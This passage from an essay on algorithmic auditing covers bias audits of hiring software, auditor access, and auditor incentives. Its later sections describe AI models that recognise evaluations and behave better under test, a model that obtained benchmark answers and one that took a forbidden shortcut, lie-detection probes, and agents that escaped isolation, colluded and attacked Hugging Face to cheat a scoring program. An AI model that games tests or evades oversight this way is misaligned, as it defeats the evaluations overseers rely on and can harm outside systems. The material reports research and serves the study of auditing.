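All four answers can be true at once. A model could have had a ratio of 0.85 in the reference group and 0.75 among applicants for a particular job, if the applicants' play differed more by race than the reference group's. The code would have worked as promised, but the applicants would still have had unequal results. Pooling that job's results with those of hundreds of others would have raised the overall ratio above 0.8.

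The company's own testing guide, which Wilson and colleagues quote, told staff to separate the data by position and location and calculate the ratios for every combination. The company therefore could not fairly object that analysing each position was an unusual standard.

The company said that after release it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. If it did, it is surprising that 82 positions had adverse impact over the four years. It may have replaced some models only after they had screened many people, or its retests may have had too little data. The 2020 auditors could have looked into this, but retesting was outside their audit's scope.

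Bommasani and colleagues also looked at people who applied for several jobs, whose overall results an audit of one position can't show. Among those who applied for four, the software rejected 10 per cent all four times. It rejected 41.8 per cent of applications on average, so if its decisions had been independent, about 3 per cent of these people would have been rejected all four times (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The figure was higher partly because pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so a poor session could hurt their chances at several employers. Every employer could have had an impact ratio of 1.0 even if the same people were repeatedly rejected.

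### One problem or at least 17

New York City's enforcement agency checked 32 companies that had published bias audits under Local Law 144. The state comptroller's office later reviewed the agency's work and examined the same companies. According to DLA Piper, the agency had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. The agency had a formal procedure for these reviews and could have asked the city's technology office for help, but it had made little use of either. The gap therefore probably reflects how thoroughly each body looked, as well as differences in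 judgement about the same evidence.

The comptroller's figure counts problems, not companies, so it doesn't show that the agency was right about one case in 17. If the 17 problems were at 17 different companies, including the one the agency had flagged, the two reviewers would agree about 16 of the 32 companies, and Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.06, barely better than chance. If the problems were all at five companies, again including the flagged one, the reviewers would agree about 28, and kappa would be about 0.30. A list of each reviewer's verdict on each company would show how often they actually agreed.

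No one has established how many of the 17 potential violations were real. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, including one to consult the technology office more often, but declined to investigate all the potential violations. The companies came from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, and they may not be typical of employers covered by the law.

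Researchers could test directly whether auditors agree by giving several of them the same documents and data and having them work separately. Any difference in their verdicts would have to come from their methods or judgement. The researchers could then repeat the test with auditors who gather their own evidence, to see how much more disagreement arises from differences in what each auditor asks for and receives.

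### Scores that change with the file format

Even a careful auditor will struggle to repeat a finding if the system gives the same person different scores. The auditors of Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer job applicants' personalities, tested for this using real applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles. They submitted these in different forms, changing details that should not matter, and compared the scores.

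Both products gave substantially different personality profiles depending on whether they received someone's CV or their LinkedIn page. Crystal often scored the same CV differently when the auditors submitted it as a PDF and as plain text. The vendors treated these inputs as interchangeable, so the auditors could test the products against the vendors' own assumptions without deciding whether personality is a sensible basis for hiring.

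Psychologists usually measure this kind of reliability by the correlation between two sets of scores for the same people. According to a standard textbook cited in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, a correlation of 0.80 is adequate for comparing groups, but it should be at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals.

The higher standard makes sense when an employer uses a cutoff. Suppose an employer interviews the top half of applicants and the scores follow a normal distribution. The share of applicants who would get a different result if the software scored them again is

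arccos(*r*) ÷ π,

where *r* is the correlation and the angle is in radians. At a correlation of 0.80, about 20 per cent of applicants would change sides. At 0.90 the share is 14 per cent, and even at 0.95 it is 10 per cent.

An impact ratio may not reveal that software makes unreliable decisions about individuals. Software that selected applicants by tossing a coin would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample, and a second auditor would get the same result. According to the stability audit, several influential audits, including the one of pymetrics, had not considered reliability.

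The pymetrics models gave the same score whenever they received the same game data, so researchers could rerun them exactly. That does not show that a person who played again on another day would get a similar score. To test that, the auditors would have needed people to play twice.

### Choosing which result to report

An auditor who has calculated many correct figures can still mislead readers by publishing only some of them. The figures below all come from Bommasani and colleagues' data.

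| What the auditor reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Black applicants' pooled rate divided by white applicants' | 0.90 |
| Positions with adverse impact on men | 0.1% |
| Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, after correction | 10.6% |
| Positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, before correction | 17.6% |
| Black applicants' applications that went to the 82 positions | 25.9% |
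| Black applicants who applied for at least one of the 82 positions | 30.7% |
| Black women's applications that went to positions with adverse impact on Black women | 43.8% |

A vendor could advertise the first two figures and a campaigner could quote the last. Wording matters too. Stanford HAI's article gives 26 per cent as the share of Black *applicants* who applied to affected positions, but in the paper it is the share of Black applicants' *applications* that went to those positions.

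The auditor also chooses the threshold. The model that the 2020 auditors tested met the four-fifths rule at cutoffs up to the 80th percentile, so an employer could not have used a pass at the 50th percentile to predict the result of interviewing only the top tenth. The sample matters too, because a reference group may give a better ratio than the people who applied.

An auditor who tries several analyses is more likely to find a favourable result. Suppose software has a fault that any one analysis would detect 80 per cent of the time. If an auditor runs five independent analyses, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will miss the fault (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and the vendor could publish that one. Real analyses of the same records overlap, so the chance would usually be lower. A critic can abuse the same freedom, because running many tests on even-handed software multiplies false alarms,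 as monthly checks do.

The 2020 auditors trained new models with different ways of filling in missing data and told pymetrics that one was the "fairest" overall, although it recognised fewer of the employer's successful staff than the original did (68 per cent, compared with 75 per cent). The published paper left these results out "for brevity" and reported that no alternative had outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance. The omission need not have been dishonest, since Wilson and colleagues may have meant that no model was better overall, but someone who read only the paper would not learn that pymetrics could have chosen a fairer but less accurate model.

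### Registration, shared protocols and duplicate audits

Auditors could limit selective reporting by registering their plan before they see the results. The plan would state which groups they will compare, how they will combine positions, which cutoff they will use and how they will handle missing data. Readers could then check whether any planned result was missing from the report. Auditors could still explore the data afterwards, but would have to label those findings as unplanned.

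The 2020 auditors kept their methods secret because publishing the plan early would have let the vendor prepare for the test. They could have kept the plan secret and still shown that they wrote it before the test by depositing a sealed copy with a university or regulator and opening it when they published.

A registered audit can still be narrow. The contract for the 2020 audit set its scope in advance and excluded retesting released models. A company could register an audit of only its strongest product, commission that audit and report every result honestly, and buyers might still assume that its other products had passed.

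Audits are easier to compare when every auditor follows the same protocol. In Bandy's review, agreement between two readers improved greatly once they had clarified their categories. But a bad protocol can make auditors agree on the wrong answer. New York City's example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and employers, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Auditors who follow it could all report a ratio of 0.98 for positions A and B above. The city could fix this by requiring results for each position and setting a rule for positions with few applicants.

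Duplicate audits can catch mistakes that a plan or protocol does not prevent, such as a spreadsheet error or a careless reading of the evidence. A regulator would not need to duplicate every audit. If one audit in ten would come out differently the second time, repeating 20 chosen at random would have an 88 per cent chance of revealing at least one such audit (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The second auditor should not see the first one's conclusion, and some duplicates should start from the vendor's original records, because the same incomplete file could otherwise mislead both auditors.

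Repeating an audit requires someone to keep the records. Under their agreement with pymetrics, Bommasani and colleagues had access to the data until the end of 2025, could not share it without the company's consent and had to delete it when the agreement ended. Another company bought pymetrics in August 2022, and a team that wanted to check the count of 82 positions would have to ask that company for the data.

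## How much access an auditor needs, and whether systems behave differently under test

To repeat an audit, a second auditor needs access to the system as well as the records. Auditors and companies disagree about how much access an audit requires. A vendor of hiring software might let an auditor submit invented CVs and see the scores. It might also hand over records of past decisions, or let the auditor inspect the model to trace how a career break changed a score. With each step, the auditor learns more about the software and the vendor exposes more of its business.

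### The dispute over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than submitting inputs and reading outputs. Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones might cause trouble. They can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is no fault. With only this access, they also can't examine a product's parts separately, so if a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, they can't tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer.

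White-box access makes the search more efficient, because the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most. The auditor can also retrain a copy of the model to check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to users' politics. An auditor with black-box access could compare its answers to conservative and liberal users on a limited number of questions. White-box access would also let the auditor check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish the two groups. If they don't, the model is unlikely to treat the groups differently on questions the auditor never asked.

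Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results, which they call "outside-the-box" access. For example, if an auditor knew that most of the people who rated a model's training examples were young men, the auditor could test for biases this might have caused.

Cen and Alur treat black-box access to the finished model as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Access to the training data, training methods and design can't replace it, because the same data and design can produce models that behave differently. Black-box tests also reveal fewer secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on several vendors' products.

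Whether the minimum access is enough depends on what the auditor wants to find out. New York City's impact ratios concern outcomes, so Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor who knows what the applicants are like needs more access to calculate them. An auditor does need more to examine a developer's reasoning. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts that attracted angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the formula early on could have asked Facebook to justify the weight.

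Both papers accept that some audits need more than black-box access, so they disagree less than the first one's title suggests. They differ mainly on how often deeper access is needed. Casper and colleagues want it whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny, while Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

Companies object that deeper access could expose trade secrets, personal data and security weaknesses. These risks are real, since someone who copied a model's parameters could run it without its safeguards. Some laws also limit what auditors can demand. The risk assessment rules in California's consumer privacy law, for example, do not require a business to reveal trade secrets. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union on the AI Act in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access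 to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

They propose three kinds of protection. Auditors could analyze the model remotely on the company's servers without being able to copy its parameters, or work in a secure room on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts and professional rules could also set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Evaluators embedded in AI companies already work partly in this way. Remote analysis may not fully protect the parameters, because an auditor could reconstruct them from some combinations of results.

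### What access, queries and computing power each contribute

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far one resource can make up for another. They note that auditors do not always get even black-box access. After OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, for example, the outside investigators could not query the main model involved.

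Goyal and colleagues simulated each auditor with a "probe", a neural network trained to perform an audit using examples with known answers. They varied the number of queries, the size of the probe (to represent the auditor's computing capacity) and its level of access to the audited model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the raw score or probabilities behind the output. Further levels added hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with the one closest to the output.

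| Audit task | Models audited | Queries or transcripts | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a falsified response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Seeing inside the model |
| Detect a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Seeing one hidden layer |

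The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average outputs for two groups. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

This makes sense because the gap depends only on outputs, and the main difficulty is sampling error. Suppose software advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, and an auditor submits *n* applications from each group. If the auditor simply compares the two rates, the standard error of the gap is

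√((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ *n*) = 0.7 ÷ √*n*.

This is about 0.49 with 2 applications per group and about 0.10 with 50. An auditor who inspected the hidden layers would still have the same few applications.

**Falsified responses.** In this task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured the probe's detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random falsified response as more suspicious than a random honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

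When the probe received only yes-or-no outputs, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had, because a "yes" looks the same for every CV. On average, adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added 0.05, probably because it retained more detail about the input. Together, these gains raised the average to only about 0.69, though that average includes probes with very little data or computing capacity.

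The experiment also assumed that the developer passed on the internal calculations that had produced the false answer. A developer who fabricated those too would be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues expect fabricating them to be more difficult than changing a single output, because the fabricated layers would have to be consistent with one another.

The lie-detection test for language models used transcripts in which a model was told either to be truthful or to deceive, then judged whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table shows the AUROC for different combinations of access and data.

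| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a company could offer an auditor one layer instead of the whole model without much loss. However, the average AUROC from the text alone was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral's score also kept improving as the probe was given deeper layers, so a rule based on Gemma could leave an auditor of Mistral with too little access.

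A lie-detection probe with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 93 per cent of lies and wrongly flag 7 per cent of honest replies. If 1 reply in 100 is a lie, then among 10,000 replies it would correctly flag 93 and wrongly flag 693.

The probes were also worse at detecting kinds of lies missing from their training data, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, it was close to chance for two of the models. Training on more transcripts often made detection of these unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies in those transcripts. An auditor can't assume that access to internals will reveal a form of deception that nobody has collected examples of.

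The fairness and falsification tasks used small classifiers with only five inputs, trained on artificial data. The auditors were simulated, and the researchers knew the right answers, which a real auditor usually does not. Their charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so an auditor with one attempt would often do worse, though a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The experiments are good evidence that the useful level of access depends on the question, but a regulator should not copy the exact trade-offs into a rule.

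### What privacy protection does to a fairness audit

An auditor can estimate a fairness gap from outputs alone, but those outputs must be accurate, and companies often reduce or disguise data to protect people's privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how this affects audit results. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia, and another to predict who had public health insurance among 221,702 people in New York State. They calculated the racial gaps from complete audit data, then repeated the audits with lower-quality data.

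The auditor did well when given counts of each group's correct and incorrect predictions, even after the researchers had added random noise to protect individuals. This technique is called differential privacy, and a setting, ε, determines the amount of noise. In the version they used, the standard deviation of the noise in each count is √2 ÷ ε, or about 3 people when ε is 0.5 and 28 when it is 0.05. An error of 28 people changes a selection rate by 28 percentage points in a group of 100, but by 2.8 points in a group of 1,000. The audits were therefore reliable at ε = 0.05 when the sample had more than 5,000 people, but needed an ε of about 0.5 when it had 1,000.

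Counts of past decisions can be enough to support a legal finding. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to examine the tax authority's software for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination. But an auditor who receives only overall counts can't break them down, and could miss a gap between groups in one job that disappears when an employer combines the figures for all its jobs.

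Individual records allow this, but only if they are reasonably complete. Removing 70 per cent of the records reduced the share of estimates that fell within the full audit's 95 per cent confidence interval from 100 to 68 per cent. The share was about 73 per cent when only 1 per cent of the disadvantaged group's values for the most important inputs were missing. The audit of the insurance model became unreliable when just two or three of the least important inputs were left out. An auditor who doesn't know which inputs a model uses might not notice that any are missing.

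Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns in real ones, performed worst. Vendors promote it as a way to share data without exposing anyone. Zaccour and colleagues tried four programs for generating it. One consistently produced data in which the groups appeared to fare equally, whatever the true gap, and the others also made the gaps look smaller. For the three programs with reported figures, no more than 8 per cent of estimates fell within the full audit's interval. An auditor who relied on such data could give false assurance even if the calculations were correct.

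The researchers created the largest gaps artificially, by changing people's recorded race after the model had made its predictions, so the size of the synthetic data's errors in measuring those gaps may not be typical. But synthetic data also understated the smaller gaps that arose naturally. A company worried about privacy would do better to release noisy counts from real records than detailed synthetic records.

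### When the tested system differs from the one in use

Black-box results are faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice only if the auditor's queries reach the same system as real users' queries and that system treats both alike. Cen and Alur write that such results are "guaranteed to be faithful", and they contrast software with recruiters, who could change their decisions during an audit. However, they also list manipulation by the audited party as a problem for future work.

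Some Volkswagen diesel cars behaved differently under test. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two of them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and reported the results in 2014. Both cars had met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory, but on the road they emitted between about 5 and 35 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised laboratory tests and ran the emission controls fully only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Repeating the laboratory test would have given the same favourable result each time, so the result was reliable but not a valid measure of emissions on the road.

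The system under test can also differ from the one in use even when no one is being dishonest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters but different safeguards. Fable is available to the public and blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity that Mythos answers for approved users. Anthropic also gave outside testers different versions of the model, some trained to avoid harm and some not. A tester who wants to know the worst the model could do should use a version without safeguards, but would learn little from it about how Fable responds when a member of the public makes the same request.

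The hiring software an auditor tests may also differ from the software employers use. A vendor might give the auditor its newest version while most employers still use last year's, or leave on a setting that employers usually turn off. An audit report should therefore identify the version, the settings and any filters or instructions used with the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to behave differently during emissions tests. A language model can recognise that it is being tested even if nobody designed it to, an ability called evaluation awareness.

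In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They gave the models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real uses, then asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, so the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would usually give a random test a higher score than a random real conversation. In each of the three closed-model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

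*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near the level of US models within a few months.

These scores show what a model can recognise when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that they do not establish whether the model had recognised the test while answering the original prompt. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers the questions honestly, but nobody has tested that assumption. The source of the transcripts also affects the scores. All the models tended to judge conversations involving Claude models as more realistic than those involving other models, so a comparison that mixes sources can rank the models wrongly.

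Auditors cannot reliably detect test awareness by reading only what a model writes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of a model in April 2026, reports that in 6.5 per cent of the model's turns, researchers found signs of test awareness in its internal activity but not in its output. In another 0.8 per cent the signs appeared only in the output, and in 0.3 per cent they appeared in both. An auditor who read only the output would have missed about six in seven of these cases.

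### How much awareness changes the result

Recognising a test matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well when it does. The auditor would observe misbehaviour in

0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.01,

or 1 per cent of tests. In 100 tests, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all would be about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰), compared with less than 1 per cent if the model never recognised a test (0.95¹⁰⁰). Running thousands more tests would give a more precise estimate of 1 per cent, which is still the wrong figure.

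The auditor could correct the estimate if the effect of awareness of being tested on behaviour were known, but the effect varies between models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's models an artificial task that offered a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt stated that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. peralice calls the findings tentative, and they come from one task. Both versions of the task were tests, so even the 34 per cent may not match what Fable 5.2 does in real use.

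*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, although it examined the change in behaviour closely in just one model. A high detection score alone is therefore not evidence that a model behaves differently when audited.

Awareness of being tested can also make a system look worse than it is. A model that treats a situation as a simulation may act recklessly because it predicts no real consequences, which could cause a false alarm. In tests of ability, awareness can inflate the score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web search benchmark and obtained the benchmark's answers, so those results did not measure how well it could search.

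This uncertainty has limited what one outside evaluator could conclude. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo Research's account of its early tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo had found no serious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend) without substantial further experiments. If Apollo had published the absence of misbehaviour as a good result, readers would have trusted the model more than the evidence justified.

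Companies could help by measuring how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness that seemed to influence a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit's findings slightly or disregard them.

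### Remedies and what each one misses

In an unannounced test, the auditor uses the product as an ordinary customer would, without telling the company when the test will take place. This makes it harder for the company to prepare a special version, and the auditor can compare the results with those of an announced test. The method works only after release, and the auditor usually gets black-box access at most. It also does less to prevent the model from detecting a test, because the model responds to the content of the task, and an invented applicant's CV may look artificial whoever submits it.

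To check whether a vendor has supplied the version of its hiring software in live use, an auditor could run a random sample of real applications through the supplied version and compare the results with the original decisions. If the vendor had supplied a different model that changed 1 per cent of decisions, a sample of 300 applications would have about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one mismatch (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

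This assumes that the software always gives the same result for the same application. Language models often don't, so the auditor would have to compare how often each result occurs. The vendor could also have altered the records, so the auditor could ask some applicants what decisions they received.

Real records can make tests of language models more realistic too. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, removing the last response and having a new model write a replacement. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the original model. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the identity of the original model explained 8 to 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. Past conversations also can't show how a new model will handle a situation that no user has created.

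A company could publish a digital fingerprint of its model's parameters and attach a cryptographic proof to each answer. The proof would confirm that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer, without revealing the parameters. If customers received the same kind of proof as the auditor, they could check that they were using the model that passed the audit.

Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation, especially for large models, and they cover only the parts of the product included in the calculation. A proof about a CV-scoring model would not reveal that the vendor had changed the program that extracts text from the CVs. It also would not help with evaluation awareness, because a model that behaves differently under test has the same parameters in both situations.

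Researchers can look for signs of test awareness inside a model, suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which, after this suppression, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. This is consistent with awareness having restrained the misbehaviour. Hobbhahn cautions that questions about the cause remain, and suppressing the signs might also have disturbed other parts of the model.

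The method requires access that companies rarely give outsiders, and it depends on correctly identifying the signals. The lie-detection probes, for example, performed well on familiar lies but much worse on new ones. An auditor would also need to confirm that the internals belonged to the model in use, by comparing the inspected model's answers with live records or checking a cryptographic proof. Of these four remedies, only unannounced testing can usually proceed without the company's cooperation.

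## Who chooses, pays and limits the auditor

Companies cooperate most readily with auditors they have chosen. A vendor that hires an auditor for its hiring software may open its records and let the auditor question its engineers, but it can hire someone else next year. A journalist who applies for jobs with invented CVs has no client to lose, but usually learns only which applicants got an interview. A regulator can demand the vendor's records, but may have only a handful of examiners for hundreds of vendors. Goyal and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for AI models, between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger number of more independent auditors with less access.

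The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, argues in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* that outside auditors could reduce conflicts of interest compared with a company's internal reviews, and bring in a wider range of expertise. How much outside auditors reduce those conflicts depends on who can dismiss them.

### What an honest report can cost

Suppose a vendor pays an auditor $50,000 a year, and a failing report makes the vendor 40 percentage points more likely to leave. If the auditor would otherwise have kept the client for five more years, the failing report costs it an average of

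0.4 × 5 × $50,000 = $100,000.

A regulator could fine auditors for false reports. If it rechecks one report in five and always recognises a false one, the fine has to exceed $500,000 ($100,000 ÷ 0.2), ten times the yearly fee, before an auditor earns more by reporting honestly. If the vendor can't choose its auditor, honest reporting no longer loses the auditor $100,000, and a much smaller fine is enough.

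Defenders of hired auditors reply that a good reputation is worth more than any one client. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts and collapsed as a result. But reputation deters false reports only if the auditor expects someone to discover them, and the risk of ruin did not stop Andersen. Enron had paid the firm about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

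### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest experiment on auditors' incentives comes from environmental regulation. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to have regular pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

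The researchers randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system and left the others in the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

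Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). When the researchers measured the emissions independently, they found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully only at the plants in the new one. This is good evidence that incentives changed the reports, because these auditors' skills and equipment were the same at both sets of plants.

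The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those of plants in the old system, roughly the distance from the middle of a normal distribution to its 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator could close them down.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got the first three changes at the same time. The accuracy bonus started later, but by then auditors also had a year's experience with the rechecks. A government that copied only the random assignment might therefore get a smaller improvement.

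### What would carry over to algorithms

Random assignment and central payment can be used whatever the auditor examines. New York City could charge a fee to each employer covered by its bias audit law, pay auditors from the pooled fees, and assign each employer an auditor at random from an approved list. Employers could then no longer look for a lenient auditor. They might also cooperate less with an auditor they had not chosen, so the city would have to give auditors a legal right to the records.

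A regulator would find it harder to choose an independent auditor for the most advanced AI models, because few organisations can evaluate them. If only four were qualified and the regulator ruled out two that had recently worked for the developer, only two would be left. An evaluator might also be lenient with one company so that others would keep giving it access, unless the regulator controlled access to all of them.

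A second auditor can recheck some findings about algorithms by recalculating an impact ratio from the same records or resubmitting the same pairs of CVs to the same version of the software. This can be more exact than rechecking a chimney's emissions, which change from day to day. Rechecking also lets a small public staff cover more vendors. Ten examiners could examine 120 vendors a year if each vendor took one examiner a month, or recheck about 500 reports by private auditors if each report took a week.

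Other findings cannot be checked by measurement the way a pollution reading can. For example, two auditors may disagree about whether a vendor's oversight is adequate. If a regulator paid the first auditor a bonus for agreeing with the second, the first would have a reason to guess what the second would write.

A regulator could partly solve this by planting a known fault. For example, it could secretly alter a model to mark down older applicants, give it to auditors and see which of them found the fault. Researchers have tried something similar with a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team that could inspect the model and its training data discovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only submit queries did not. A regulator that penalised missed faults would therefore need to give every auditor enough access to find them. Planted faults also test only whether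 auditors can find the kinds of fault the regulator thought of.

### Six days at OpenAI

An auditor who takes no fee can still depend on the company for access. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a shared software repository, and some of them then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

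METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes both the findings and the terms of the outside inquiry. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so they could cheat it.

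The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were they in use or only being tested?
- What instructions had the agents received?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Readers could therefore learn from the report how the agents had cooperated, but not whether OpenAI had made a repeat less likely.

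During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample over-represented agents that joined the attack, so it was a poor basis for estimating how many of the communicating agents did so. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some from the earlier set. The investigators then revised and expanded their report considerably. It would have been less complete if OpenAI had kept to the single two-day visit it originally planned.

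**Tools.** OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved and blocked access to it after the incident, so the investigators could study what it had done but not test what it would do in a slightly different situation. They also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse transcripts that were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR warned that the agents had made errors and that their biases had probably influenced the investigators' impressions.

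OpenAI could redact anything from the published report that was not already public, except the inquiry's general scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

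METR took no payment, which removed one reason to please OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models for the analysis. It also still needed AI companies to invite it back. The investigators acknowledged that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

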